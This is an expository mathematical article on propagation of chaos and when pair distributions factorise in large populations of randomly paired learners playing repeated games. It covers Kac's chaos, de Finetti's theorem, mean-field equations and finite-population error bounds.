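# Propagation of chaos and independent initial strategies: when pair distributions factorise in large populations of learners

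## Populations of learners and the pair distribution

Propagation of chaos is a property of some large systems of interacting individuals. If the individuals start out statistically independent, the members of any small group stay nearly independent of one another later on, and the approximation improves as the system grows. "Chaos" here is an old physics term for a lack of correlation and is unrelated to the butterfly effect. Mathematicians first proved results of this kind for gases, whose molecules collide in pairs. Similar reasoning now supports models of learning in which members of a population adjust their strategies by playing a game against one another.

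When a thousand learners influence each other, modellers cannot solve the equations for the whole system directly. If any two of the learners are independent, modellers can instead describe the population with a single equation for a typical learner. Whether this is valid depends on how the learners start, whom they meet and how long one follows them.

### Strategies and their distributions

Each of N learners has a strategy, meaning the numbers that determine how it plays, such as its probability of cooperating. The starting strategies and the choice of partners are random, so the strategies s₁, …, s_N at a later time t are also random.

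The single-learner distribution, μ₁, gives the probability that one learner's strategy lies in any given range. The pair distribution, μ₂, gives the joint probabilities for the strategies of two different learners, and the k-learner distribution, μₖ, does the same for k of them. Integrating μ₂ over the second learner's strategy gives μ₁, but μ₁ does not generally determine μ₂ because it doesn't describe how the two strategies depend on each other.

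The exception is independence. The pair distribution factorises when, for any two sets of strategies A and B,

μ₂(A × B) = μ₁(A) · μ₁(B).

When the pair distribution factorises, knowing one learner's strategy gives no information about the other's. The probabilities here refer to many repetitions of the whole process. The empirical distribution instead describes the actual spread of strategies in one population in a single run, giving each of the N learners weight 1/N.

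### A model of selfish learners

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) built a model that makes both the difficulty and the usual way around it easy to see. Two learners who meet play a repeated game. In each round, both choose whether to cooperate or defect. After each round the game continues with probability 0.9999, so it lasts 10,000 rounds on average. Their standard example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

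A strategy in this model consists of the probability of cooperating in the first round and four probabilities of cooperating in later rounds, one for each possible outcome of the previous round (both cooperated, only the learner did, only the partner did, neither did). Game theorists call such strategies memory-one. Each is a point in the five-dimensional cube [0,1]⁵, and some familiar strategies are corners of the cube. Always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move, is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The expected payoff π(p, q) for a learner with strategy p facing a partner with strategy q is a quotient of two determinants. The payoff and its derivatives are bounded on the whole cube as long as the continuation probability stays below 1.

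Time runs in learning steps. Before each step the whole population splits afresh into random pairs, every possible split having the same probability. This is random pairing. Each pair plays its repeated game, and then both partners change their strategies simultaneously:

p′ = proj( p + η ∇ₚ π(p, q) )

q′ = proj( q + η ∇_q π(q, p) )

The gradient ∇ₚ π(p, q) points in the direction that raises the learner's own payoff fastest while the partner's strategy stays fixed. The learning rate η, which is 0.001 in the simulations, scales the step. Proj clips the result to the cube, so an updated probability of 1.0015 becomes 1 and a negative one becomes 0. The rule gives no weight to the partner's payoff and does not account for the partner's own learning.

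Each learner draws its initial strategy from the same distribution, independently of the others. McAvoy and colleagues mostly draw each of the five probabilities from the arcsine distribution, which puts much of its weight near 0 and 1, and sometimes from the uniform distribution. They also draw a single learner's five probabilities independently of each other, but only the independence between learners matters for whether the pair distribution factorises.

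The population can also consist of separate groups, with random pairing only inside each group. Group sizes range from two, where the same partners always meet, to the whole population. McAvoy and colleagues ran both extremes 100 times with 1,000 learners. In fixed pairs, the mean payoff ended close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. In the single large group, it fell at first and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. Both cases had the same starting distribution and update rule and differed only in who met whom, so a theory that ignores how partners' strategies are related could not predict both results.

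### The mean payoff

Random pairing gives the expected mean payoff a simple form. Fix one way of splitting the population into pairs. Learner i's expected payoff is the integral of π over the joint distribution of its own strategy and its partner's. All learners draw their starting strategies from one distribution and the pairing rule favours nobody, so this joint distribution is the same whichever two learners one picks. (Probabilists call such a population exchangeable.) The population average is therefore an average of N equal terms. Since the new split does not depend on the current strategies, averaging over all splits changes nothing either, and what remains is

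mean payoff at time t = ∫ π(s, s′) μ₂(ds, ds′; t).

A similar formula holds when partners are fixed, but the integral is over the joint distribution of two partners, which can be very different from that of two learners who are not partners.

A game of one round is enough to show how much can hang on the pair distribution. Keep the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and suppose that half of a very large population cooperates and half defects. The single-learner distribution is then completely known, and the mean payoff is still open:

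| How partners go together | Both cooperate | One of each | Both defect | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| Always the same | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Always different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

A mixed pair earns 0 and 5, an average of 2.5 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1, an average of 2 when both kinds of pair are equally common. Sorting like with like thus lowers the mean here. In general, if the two players cooperate with probabilities x and y, the first one's payoff is 1 − x + 4y − xy. Only the last term involves both strategies in a way that averaging cannot separate. If m is the average probability of cooperating, the mean payoff is

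1 + 3m − m² − cov(x, y),

where the covariance cov(x, y) is zero for independent partners. Replacing the pair distribution by a product gets everything right except that last term.

The size of the error depends on the game. In any one-round game with two actions, the covariance is multiplied by the sum of the two payoffs for matching actions minus the sum of the two for differing actions, which here is 3 + 1 − 0 − 5 = −1. McAvoy and colleagues also simulated the "battle of the sexes", in which partners do best by choosing different actions. Its payoffs are 1 and 0 for matching and 3 and 2 for differing, so the factor is −4. In one round of that game, independent partners average at most 1.5625, whatever the single-learner distribution, whereas partners who always differ average 2.5. In the repeated version, learners in fixed pairs came close to the best average, but randomly paired learners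 had trouble reaching it.

There are also games in which the factor is zero. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. In a single round the payoff is b·y − c·x, so the mean payoff does not depend on how players are paired. It does depend on pairing when the game is repeated. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners react only to the partner's last move, and a player's degree of reciprocity r is its probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the partner defects. A learner's gradient against a partner with reciprocity r contains the factor b·r − c. The learner becomes more cooperative if r exceeds c/b, because the cooperation it gets in return is then worth more than the cost of its own, and less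 cooperative if r is below c/b. The same learner can therefore move in opposite directions depending on whom it has just met, so the pair distribution governs the learning as well as the payoffs.

### Why the equations do not close

A learner's next strategy depends on its own present strategy and its partner's. Computing μ₁ at time t + 1 therefore requires μ₂ at time t, which is an obstacle to writing an equation for μ₁ alone.

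So one needs an equation for μ₂ as well. In a given step, two learners are each other's partners with probability 1/(N − 1), and their current pair distribution is then enough to determine the next one. Otherwise they meet two different partners, so their two new strategies depend on four current ones, and the equation involves μ₄. The change in μ₄ in turn depends mostly on μ₈. McAvoy and colleagues show that, in the limit of an infinite population, the k-learner distribution at one step depends only on the 2k-learner distribution at the previous step.

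A chain of this sort is called a hierarchy. The corresponding hierarchy for a gas adds one particle at each level, whereas this one doubles the number of learners, because every learner meets another at every time step. After ten steps, one learner's strategy can depend on as many as 1,024 starting strategies, which is more than the 1,000 learners in the simulations. Those simulations took on the order of 100,000 steps to reach high payoffs. In a finite population the chain stops at the joint distribution of all N learners, but finding that distribution is the original problem.

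Solving for the distributions numerically on a grid does not help much, because the number of cells grows too quickly with the number of learners. McAvoy and colleagues solved a simplified version this way, reducing strategies to two probabilities and dividing each into 50 intervals, which gives 2,500 cells for the single-learner distribution. On the same grid, the pair distribution would need more than 6 million cells and the four-learner distribution about 39 trillion. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) describes the same obstacle in terms of individual learners. One can write a differential equation for each of n learners, but the rewards couple the equations, and the system becomes intractable as n grows.

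Factorisation cuts the chain at its first link. Put the product of two single-learner distributions in place of μ₂, and the equation for one learner becomes

μ₁(E; t + 1) = ∫∫ K(s, s′; E) μ₁(ds; t) μ₁(ds′; t),

where K(s, s′; E) equals 1 if a learner with strategy s who meets a partner with strategy s′ ends up in the set E, and 0 if not. Only μ₁ appears on either side. This is the mean-field equation. It has a price, since μ₁ now enters twice and the equation is nonlinear, while the exact equation for the whole population is linear (and hopelessly large).

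Authors differ in how fully they justify this factorisation. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019) simply states that with many agents and random binary interactions, the two-agent distribution splits into two independent ones. McAvoy and colleagues argue that if the starting strategies are independent, the product form holds at every finite step once N has gone to infinity. Wolfe and Plotkin change the dynamics so that each learner steps along its average gradient against the whole population, which makes its next strategy depend on all N current strategies through their empirical distribution. Their model has no random meetings, so the only randomness is in the starting strategies and, in some runs, in learning rates that differ between learners.

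### From gases to learners

Physicists faced the same gap in the nineteenth century. To calculate how often molecules with velocities v₁ and v₂ collide, Maxwell in 1867 and Boltzmann in 1872 assumed that the density of pairs about to collide was the product f(v₁)f(v₂) of two single-molecule densities. Boltzmann introduced this condition "with neither justification nor name" (Brown and Myrvold 2008, *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics*). Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest named it the *Stosszahlansatz*, or assumption about the number of collisions, in 1912. Maxwell had made a different assumption in 1860, that the three velocity components of one molecule are independent (Gyenis 2017, *Maxwell and the normal distribution*), which resembles the independence of the five probabilities inside one learner's strategy. In 1956 Mark Kac proved a theorem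 about the product form, replacing Newton's mechanics with a random process in which pairs of particles collide at random times and with random outcomes. He could not require an exact product, because interactions generally destroy it at once (Mischler and Mouhot 2011, *Kac's Program in Kinetic Theory*). He instead required the joint distribution of any fixed number of particles to approach a product as N grows, and proved for a simplified gas that this weaker property, if it holds at the start, persists over any bounded time interval. Henry McKean extended the proof to a more realistic collision model and applied the idea to diffusions, in which particles move continuously under random noise. Alain-Sol Sznitman's *Topics in propagation of chaos* (1991) then treated the subject as a general theory.

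Gases that obey Newton's laws proved much harder, because no randomness enters after the start. In the 1970s Oscar Lanford derived Boltzmann's equation for hard spheres, but his derivation holds only for a small fraction of the average time between a particle's collisions. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed that limit in 2024. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) presents their result, which holds for as long as the equation has a smooth solution. Learners under random pairing resemble Kac's particles more than Newton's, because a new random draw decides who meets whom at every step. With independent starts, the proof of factorisation in an infinite population takes only a few lines.

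## Exchangeability, independence and Kac's definition of chaos

Interactions between learners destroy exact independence. Exchangeability only requires the model to treat all learners alike, which is not enough to make pair distributions factorise. Kac's notion of chaos is stronger than exchangeability but weaker than independence.

### Definitions and three examples

A population is exchangeable if relabelling the learners leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so μ₁ and μ₂ do not depend on which learners one picks. The learners of an exchangeable population are independent if the joint distribution of all N is a product:

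μ_N(A₁ × … × A_N) = μ₁(A₁) · … · μ₁(A_N).

Chaos concerns a sequence of exchangeable populations, one for each size N. The sequence is chaotic, with limit f, if for every fixed k the k-learner distribution approaches the product of k copies of f as N grows. Gottlieb, in *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos*, spells out what "approaches" means here. For any bounded continuous functions g₁, …, gₖ of a strategy,

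E[ g₁(s₁) · … · gₖ(sₖ) ] → ∫g₁ df · … · ∫gₖ df,

where E is the average over many repetitions of the process. The payoff π is a continuous function of the two strategies, so in a chaotic sequence the mean payoff approaches the value that the product form gives. Kac's own name for this was the "Boltzmann property", as Hauray and Mischler (2012), in *On Kac's Chaos And Related Problems*, note. A single population of 1,000 learners is neither chaotic nor unchaotic, just as a single number neither converges nor diverges.

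In the one-round game, several arrangements make every learner cooperate with probability 1/2. Each learner can toss its own coin, or all of them can copy a single toss. Or someone can mark half of N cards (N even) "cooperate" and half "defect", shuffle them, and deal one to each learner. All three populations are exchangeable and have the same single-learner distribution.

| How learners get their actions | Probability that two given learners both cooperate | The same for N = 1,000 | Independent | Chaotic |
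|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own coin | 1/4 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| All copy one toss | 1/2 | 0.5 | no | no |
| Shuffled cards | (N − 2) / (4(N − 1)) | 0.24975 | no | yes |

A learner who draws a "cooperate" card leaves one fewer for the others, so the actions of any two learners have covariance −1/(4(N − 1)). The actions are dependent for every N, but their covariance approaches zero as N grows. The copiers' actions have covariance 1/4 for every N. With 1,000 cards the mean payoff is 2.25025, almost the 2.25 of independent partners, while the copiers' mean payoff is 2.

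In dynamical systems, chaos means that tiny differences between two starting points grow rapidly, which is known as the butterfly effect. Kac's chaos is a property of distributions at one moment and requires no motion. Learners who each choose an action by tossing their own coin, and never change it, remain chaotic in his sense. Conversely, if one learner starts at random and follows a rule with sensitive dependence on the starting point, and all the others copy it, their future is practically unpredictable but the population isn't chaotic in Kac's sense. The two subjects do overlap in places. *A Connection Between Mixing and Kac's Chaos* (2017) relates Kac's notion to mixing, a property of certain maps that, when applied repeatedly, spread any group of starting points evenly through the available space.

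### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti found that exchangeability is closer to independence than it looks. His theorem is about an infinite sequence of yes-or-no variables, here an infinite supply of learners who each cooperate or defect. If the sequence is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution ν on the interval [0, 1] such that any particular pattern of actions among n learners, h of whom cooperate, has probability

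∫ pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ ν(dp).

To produce such a population, one can draw a single number p from ν for everybody and then let each learner cooperate with probability p, independently of the rest. The learners are conditionally independent given p, so the population is a mixture of independent populations, one for each value of p. For the copiers, ν puts weight 1/2 on each of p = 0 and p = 1.

In 1955, Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended de Finetti's theorem to variables in any compact space, as stated in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024). The extension covers the cube of memory-one strategies because the cube is compact. A random distribution Q over strategies replaces the random number p, and given Q, the learners draw their strategies from it independently.

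For such a mixture it is easy to say when pairs factorise. The probability that one learner's strategy lies in a set A is E[Q(A)], and the probability that two learners' strategies both do is E[Q(A)²]. Hence

μ₂(A × A) − μ₁(A)² = E[Q(A)²] − E[Q(A)]² = Var Q(A).

The right-hand side is zero for every A only if Q is the same in every repetition. So if pair distributions factorise in an infinite exchangeable population, all the learners are independent.

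Real populations are finite, and the exact theorem fails for them. Persi Diaconis gave a counterexample with two variables. It is the card deal with two cards, in which one learner cooperates, the other defects, and chance decides which. The learners never both cooperate, so if this were a mixture, ∫p² ν(dp) would be 0 and p would always be 0. They also never both defect, so ∫(1 − p)² ν(dp) would be 0 and p would always be 1, a contradiction. The deal can't be a mixture because dealt cards have negative covariances, which the variance formula rules out for mixtures.

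The negative covariance shrinks as the deck grows, so mixtures should reappear in the limit. *Chaoticity for multi-class systems and exchangeability within classes* (2007) states that a sequence of finite exchangeable populations converges to an infinite one if and only if the populations' empirical distributions converge to the random Q of the limit. Chaos is the special case where Q isn't random, so the mixture has a single component.

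### Pairs drawn from a single run

Finite populations have an exact counterpart to this, and it needs nothing more than counting. Stop one run at some time and write L for its empirical distribution, so that L(A) is the share of the N learners whose strategy lies in A. Now pick two learners at random, one after the other, and allow the same learner to come up twice. The two strategies then have distribution L × L. The second pick repeats the first with probability 1/N, and otherwise gives two different learners. Therefore

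L × L = (1 − 1/N) · D + (1/N) · R,

where D is the distribution over randomly chosen pairs of different learners and R the distribution obtained by listing one random learner twice. Rearranging gives D − L × L = (D − R)/N, so the total variation distance between D and L × L is at most 1/N. This holds in every run, for any strategies whatever and however the learners came by them.

Within a run, the product of the empirical distribution with itself is therefore always close to the distribution of a randomly chosen pair. With 1,000 learners and payoffs between 0 and 5, it gives the mean payoff under a fresh random pairing to within 0.005. This holds even for the copiers. In a run where the coin comes up "cooperate", every learner cooperates, so the product and the actual pairs both contain only cooperators, and everyone earns 3.

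The trouble with the copiers appears only when one averages over runs first. Their single-learner distribution is half and half, and its product with itself gives a mean payoff of 2.25. But every run yields either 3 or 1, with an average of 2. In general, μ₁ is the average of L over runs and μ₂ is the average of D, so the counting identity gives

μ₂(A × B) − μ₁(A) μ₁(B) = Cov( L(A), L(B) ) + an error of at most 1/N,

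where the covariance is taken across runs. In a large population, then, pairs fail to factorise only if the make-up of the whole population differs appreciably from one run to the next. Whether a population is chaotic comes down to whether its empirical distribution remains random as N grows. Randomness that all learners share is the obvious way for this to happen, and one run, however large, can't reveal it.

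The counting extends from pairs to k learners. Once L is given, exchangeability makes every ordering of the N strategies equally likely. Any k learners are then k draws without replacement from an urn containing the N strategies, while the product of k copies of L describes draws with replacement. The two procedures differ only when replacement brings up the same learner twice. The probability of that is

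1 − N! / (Nᵏ (N − k)!) ≤ k(k − 1) / (2N).

Averaging over runs turns the product of copies of L into a mixture of such products, one for each possible empirical distribution. Diaconis and David Freedman used this in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) to prove a version of de Finetti's theorem for finite populations. The distribution of any k out of N exchangeable learners is within k(k − 1)/(2N) of such a mixture in total variation distance. For a pair among 1,000 learners, the distance is at most 0.001. If only c different strategies are possible, the distance is also at most ck/N. The constants in the paper are twice as large because its variation distance is twice the one used here.

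### Why pairs are enough

Kac's definition imposes a condition for every k. Checking k = 2 is sufficient, and the proof goes by way of the empirical distribution.

Take a bounded continuous function g of a strategy, for example the probability of cooperating in the first round. Let ḡ = ∫g df be its average under the limit f, and let G = (g(s₁) + … + g(s_N))/N be its average over the actual population in a run. How far is G from ḡ? Squaring the gap produces N² products. In N of them a learner's deviation multiplies itself, and in the other N(N − 1) it multiplies a different learner's. By exchangeability, all products of the same kind have the same expectation, so

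E[(G − ḡ)²] = (1/N) · E[(g(s₁) − ḡ)²] + ((N − 1)/N) · E[(g(s₁) − ḡ)(g(s₂) − ḡ)].

The first term on the right tends to zero as N grows, because g is bounded. The mean squared gap therefore tends to zero exactly when the pair term does.

In the three examples, with g equal to 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors, the gap is the distance between the share of cooperators and one half. For separate tosses, the pair term is zero and the mean squared gap is 1/(4N). For the copiers, the mean squared gap is 1/4 for every N, since the share is always 0 or 1. For the cards, exactly half the learners cooperate in every run, so the gap is always zero and the slightly negative pair term exactly cancels the other term.

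Suppose pair distributions factorise in the limit, with each learner's distribution tending to f. The pair term then vanishes for every g, so every population average G converges to ḡ. In other words, the empirical distribution converges to the fixed distribution f.

To extend this to k learners, let g₁, …, gₖ be functions with values between −1 and 1, and let G₁, …, Gₖ be their averages over the population. The product G₁ · … · Gₖ is an average over all choices of k learners, repeats allowed. By exchangeability, E[g₁(s₁) · … · gₖ(sₖ)] is the expected average over choices without repeats. The urn bound on repeats implies that the two expectations differ by at most k(k − 1)/N. Each Gᵢ converges to ∫gᵢ df, so the expectation of their product converges to the product of the limits, which is Kac's condition for k. Kac's condition for all k includes k = 2, so factorisation of pairs, factorisation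 for every fixed k and convergence of the empirical distribution to a fixed one are equivalent. Gottlieb credits the link with the empirical distribution to Sznitman and Tanaka.

Pairwise independence does not generally imply joint independence. Suppose two learners toss fair coins, and a third cooperates exactly when the two tosses differ. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. The theorem is compatible with such triples, but it implies that in an exchangeable population with nearly independent pairs, this kind of dependence among three given learners must fade as the population grows. The case k = 1 is too weak, however, because the copiers have the same single-learner distribution as learners who toss their own coins.

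The equivalence concerns limits and gives no rate of convergence. Hauray and Mischler proved a version with rates, measuring the distance between two distributions by how far one must move probability to turn one into the other. For strategies with five components, their result turns a discrepancy of order 1/N for pairs into a bound for the whole population that shrinks a little more slowly than N^(−1/6). With 1,000 learners, N^(−1/6) is about 0.3, and an unspecified constant multiplies it. Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Sharp Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Langevin Dynamics, Control, and Games*, remark that it remains unclear how to convert sharp bounds for the whole population into sharp bounds for a few of its members, or the reverse. A modeller who needs an error estimate for the mean payoff does better to bound the pair distribution directly.

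### How many learners at once

Kac's definition fixes k and then lets N go to infinity. The order matters because a population can be far from independent as a whole even when any two of its members are almost independent, as with the 1,000 card holders. Exactly 500 of them are cooperators, whereas 1,000 independent coin tosses give exactly 500 heads with probability about 0.025, so the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is at least 0.975. For smaller groups, *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) quotes a result of Diaconis and Freedman on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls. The distance between drawing with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn, as long as that fraction is small.

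When strategies can take a continuum of values, the restriction on k can be tighter. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 different strategies. Drawing 38 of them with replacement produces a repeat with probability 0.51, as in the birthday problem, while drawing without replacement never does. In this example, k has to be small compared with the square root of N. Diaconis and Freedman gave examples showing that neither of their two rates can be improved in general. These rates describe the worst case, but if the learners are independent, the joint distribution of k of them is an exact product for every k up to N.

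When each particle has its own noise, the joint distribution of k particles can be closer to a product than in the worst case. Arnese and Lacker study particles that start independently, interact through their empirical distribution and receive independent random shocks. Under smoothness conditions on the interaction, the relative entropy of k particles with respect to the product form is at most of order k²/N² at any fixed time. The total variation distance is therefore at most of order k/N, which is small whenever k is small compared with N, even if k is not small compared with √N.

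The hierarchy for randomly paired learners doubles k at every step, so five steps take k from 1 to 32. With N = 1,000, the general bound k(k − 1)/(2N) is then already about 0.5. Kac's definition avoids this problem by holding the number of steps, and therefore k, fixed while N grows, so it does not justify letting the number of steps grow with N.

Entropy can measure the dependence among all N learners at once. A thousand independent fair tosses have an entropy of 1,000 bits. The card deal has about 994.7 bits, so dependence reduces the entropy by only 5.3 bits, while the copiers have one bit between them. Gottlieb proves that when the set of possible strategies is finite, chaos implies that the entropy per learner converges to the entropy of the limit f. For continuous strategies, chaos alone does not guarantee this convergence, which Hauray and Mischler treat as a separate and stronger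 notion of chaos.

### Chaos that persists

Chaos, as defined so far, is a property of a population at a single time. A dynamics propagates chaos if populations that start chaotic remain chaotic at every fixed later time. Some authors require this only for populations whose members start exactly independent. Gottlieb shows with a small example that the two requirements differ.

In terms of learners, the example is a rule by which everyone cooperates from the next step on if at least one learner cooperates now, and otherwise everyone keeps defecting. If the learners start independently, each cooperating with probability p, the chance that nobody cooperates is (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is positive, this chance tends to zero as N grows, so in the limit everyone cooperates from the next step on. When p is zero, everyone defects forever. Both outcomes are chaotic, so the rule meets the weaker requirement.

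A start with one cooperator, chosen at random, among N − 1 defectors is also chaotic, because a group of k learners contains the cooperator only with probability k/N. Its limit is the same as for p = 0, yet after one step everyone cooperates. If a coin toss decides whether to include the cooperator, the start is still chaotic with the same limit, but after one step everyone cooperates in half of the runs and everyone defects in the other half, as with the copiers.

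Modellers who draw all initial strategies independently, as McAvoy and colleagues do, need only the weaker requirement to apply the theorem from the start. The stronger one matters if they want to apply the theorem again from a later time, when the learners are only nearly independent. Gottlieb's test for the stronger requirement uses a list of starting strategies for each N, chosen so that the empirical distributions converge, and assigns the strategies to learners at random. The dynamics propagates chaos in the strong sense exactly when the population is chaotic at every later time for all such lists, with a limit that depends continuously on the starting distribution. The rule with the lone cooperator fails this test because an arbitrarily small share of cooperators at the start changes the outcome from universal defection to universal cooperation.

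## Why independent starts stay independent under random pairing

When two learners play each other and then update, each one's new strategy depends on the other's old one, so their new strategies are dependent. Fresh random pairing keeps this dependence from mattering in a large population. Two learners picked in advance have probably not met in the last few steps, their recent partners have probably not met each other either, and so on back to the start, when all strategies were independent. In an appendix, McAvoy and colleagues use this idea to derive the mean-field equation, in what they call a sketch, for the limit of an infinite population only. The same reasoning gives an explicit error for a finite population, and this error is small for a few steps and then grows very fast.

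### What the derivation assumes

F(s, s′) denotes the strategy that a learner with strategy s has after meeting a partner with strategy s′. For the selfish learners, F is the clipped gradient step, but the derivation assumes only that a learner's new strategy depends on its own strategy and its partner's, and on nobody else's.

Many other rules meet this condition. McAvoy and colleagues also simulated learners who compute no gradients, but try a random nearby strategy against their partner and keep it if the payoff improves. The derivation covers these learners too, as long as the random trials in different pairs are independent. The quantity K(s, s′; E), which is 0 or 1 for gradient learners, then becomes the probability of ending up in the set E. Gottlieb's rule, under which one cooperator converts the whole population, violates the condition. So does a random shock that changes everybody's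 payoffs in the same step, because it moves all the learners together.

The pairing has to be independent of the current strategies and of all earlier pairings. McAvoy and colleagues describe it by a map γ that assigns each learner i a partner γ(i), with γ(i) ≠ i and γ(γ(i)) = i. There are (N − 1)(N − 3) · … · 3 · 1 such maps, all equally likely, so four learners can pair up in three ways. Since the draw doesn't depend on strategies, knowing who meets whom gives no information about their strategies. It would give information from the first step if cooperators sought each other out, and from the second if the first pairs stayed together.

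The set-up treats all learners alike, so the population is exchangeable at every step and a single distribution describes every group of a given size. The learners can still differ in some respects. If each draws its own learning rate independently at random, one can treat the rate as an extra component of the strategy and proceed as before.

The independence of the starting strategies enters only once, at time 0, where it makes the k-learner distribution a product for every k.

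### One step for a group of k learners

Pick k learners and consider them together with their partners in the next step. If no two of the k are partners, this larger group has 2k members. Each pair inside the original group reduces the number by two. Let q(k, ℓ) be the probability that the larger group has ℓ members, and number the learners so that the first ℓ − k of them have partners from outside. Then

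μₖ(E₁ × … × Eₖ; t + 1) = Σ_ℓ q(k, ℓ) ∫ K(s₁, s_γ(1); E₁) · … · K(sₖ, s_γ(k); Eₖ) μ_ℓ(ds; t).

Here γ(i) = k + i if learner i has an outside partner, and γ(i) = ℓ + 1 − i otherwise. The equation is exact for every even N. The right-hand side contains μ_ℓ, whichever learners are involved, because the pairing is independent of their strategies.

A single learner always has an outside partner, so

μ₁(A; t + 1) = ∫∫ K(s₁, s₂; A) μ₂(ds₁, ds₂; t).

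For two learners there are two cases. They meet each other with probability 1/(N − 1), and otherwise they have two different outside partners:

μ₂(A × B; t + 1) = (1/(N − 1)) ∫ K(s₁, s₂; A) K(s₂, s₁; B) μ₂(ds; t)

  + ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) ∫ K(s₁, s₃; A) K(s₂, s₄; B) μ₄(ds; t).

All the dependence that the step creates between two independent learners comes from the first term. A simple rule makes its size visible. Suppose each learner either cooperates or defects, and after an encounter it cooperates only if both partners cooperated before. Half the learners cooperate at the start, on average, and their choices are independent. After one step a learner cooperates with probability 1/4. Two learners who have just met now always have the same action, so they both cooperate with probability 1/4, whereas two learners who met other partners both cooperate with probability 1/16. For two learners picked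 in advance the probability is

(1/(N − 1)) · 1/4 + ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) · 1/16 = 1/16 + 3/(16(N − 1)).

With 1,000 learners, the probability that two randomly chosen learners both cooperate after the first step exceeds the product of their individual probabilities by about 0.0002. A learner cooperates after the second step exactly when it and its new partner both cooperated after the first, so this excess changes the single-learner distribution one step later. Each learner then cooperates with probability 0.0627, instead of the 0.0625 that the mean-field equation gives.

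### The infinite population

As N grows with k fixed, the probability that any two of the k learners are partners tends to zero. Only the term with 2k learners survives:

μₖ(E₁ × … × Eₖ; t + 1) = ∫ K(s₁, sₖ₊₁; E₁) · … · K(sₖ, s₂ₖ; Eₖ) μ₂ₖ(ds; t).

Each of the k factors contains the strategies of one learner and its partner, and no strategy appears in two factors. Suppose that at time t the distribution of any number of learners is a product of copies of a single distribution f_t. The integral then splits into k double integrals, and μₖ at time t + 1 is a product of copies of

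f_{t+1}(E) = ∫∫ K(s, s′; E) f_t(ds) f_t(ds′).

This is the mean-field equation. The supposition holds at time 0, so by induction it holds at every finite step. The induction has to cover all group sizes at once, because the group doubles with each step back in time.

The equation also describes a way to sample from f_{t+1} by drawing two strategies independently from f_t, letting them meet, and keeping only the first one's new strategy. It therefore doesn't depend on how the meeting changes the partner's strategy or how the two new strategies are related. Diez (2023), in *Introduction to Propagation of Chaos and Mean-Field Systems*, makes the same point about Kac's gas, where different collision rules can lead to the same limit equation.

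We can also start with an infinite population instead of approaching it through finite ones. *Existence of independent random matching* (2007) constructs random pairings of a continuum of agents in which, for essentially any two agents, the types of their partners are independent. People had long relied on this idea without a construction. In 1908, for example, G. H. Hardy assumed that in a fairly large population "the mating may be regarded as random". If a gene has two variants with shares p and 1 − p, the offspring then carry two copies of the first with frequency p², one of each with frequency 2p(1 − p), and two copies of the second with frequency (1 − p)². These Hardy–Weinberg proportions are a pair distribution in product form.

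### From steps to a differential equation

The learning rate is small, so McAvoy and colleagues go on to derive an equation in continuous time. Let one learning step take η units of time, so that 1,000 steps with η = 0.001 make one unit. For a smooth function φ of the strategy, the mean-field equation gives

( ∫φ df_{t+η} − ∫φ df_t ) / η = ∫∫ [ φ(F(s, s′)) − φ(s) ] / η · f_t(ds) f_t(ds′).

Inside the cube of strategies, clipping has no effect once η is small enough. The quotient on the right then tends to ∇φ(s) · ∇ₛ π(s, s′), the rate at which φ changes as the learner moves along its gradient. Integrating over the partner's strategy leaves only the average gradient,

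v(s, t) = ∫ ∇ₛ π(s, s′) ρ(s′, t) ds′,

where ρ is the density of f_t. Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to ρ, and the result is

∂ρ/∂t = −∇ · (ρ v).

This is an advection equation, the kind that describes dye carried by a moving fluid. Each learner still meets one partner at a time, but it meets many partners before its strategy changes much, so only their average effect remains in the limit.

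On the faces of the cube, where some probability equals 0 or 1, McAvoy and colleagues clip the gradient by setting a component to zero if it points out of the cube. They clip for each partner separately and then average, which can give the wrong velocity. Suppose a learner's probability of cooperating after mutual defection is 0, and the corresponding component of its gradient is +1 against half of its partners and −2 against the other half. Clipping first turns the −2 into 0, so the average is +1/2 and the learner would leave the face. In the process with small steps, the learner does sometimes move off the face by η, but the average gradient just off the face is −1/2, which soon brings it back. Its distance from the face therefore stays of order η and vanishes in the limit. The correct rule is to average first and then clip, which keeps this learner on the face. The two rules agree inside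 the cube, and also on a face if all partners push the learner in the same direction.

Learners can also accumulate on the faces, and ρ is then no longer an ordinary density there. McAvoy and colleagues therefore treat ρ as a generalised function, defined by its integrals against functions such as φ.

### An error bound for finite populations

The induction for the infinite population gives no rate of convergence. It also takes a limit inside integrals over distributions that change with N, a point the sketch omits. A direct estimate in total variation distance resolves both problems.

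Let e(k, t) be the distance between the k-learner distribution after t steps and the product of k copies of f_t. With independent starts, e(k, 0) = 0. In the next step, some of the k learners may be paired with each other. There are k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs among them, and each forms with probability 1/(N − 1), so the probability that at least one forms is at most k(k − 1)/(2(N − 1)). In that case, the estimate uses the largest possible distance, 1.

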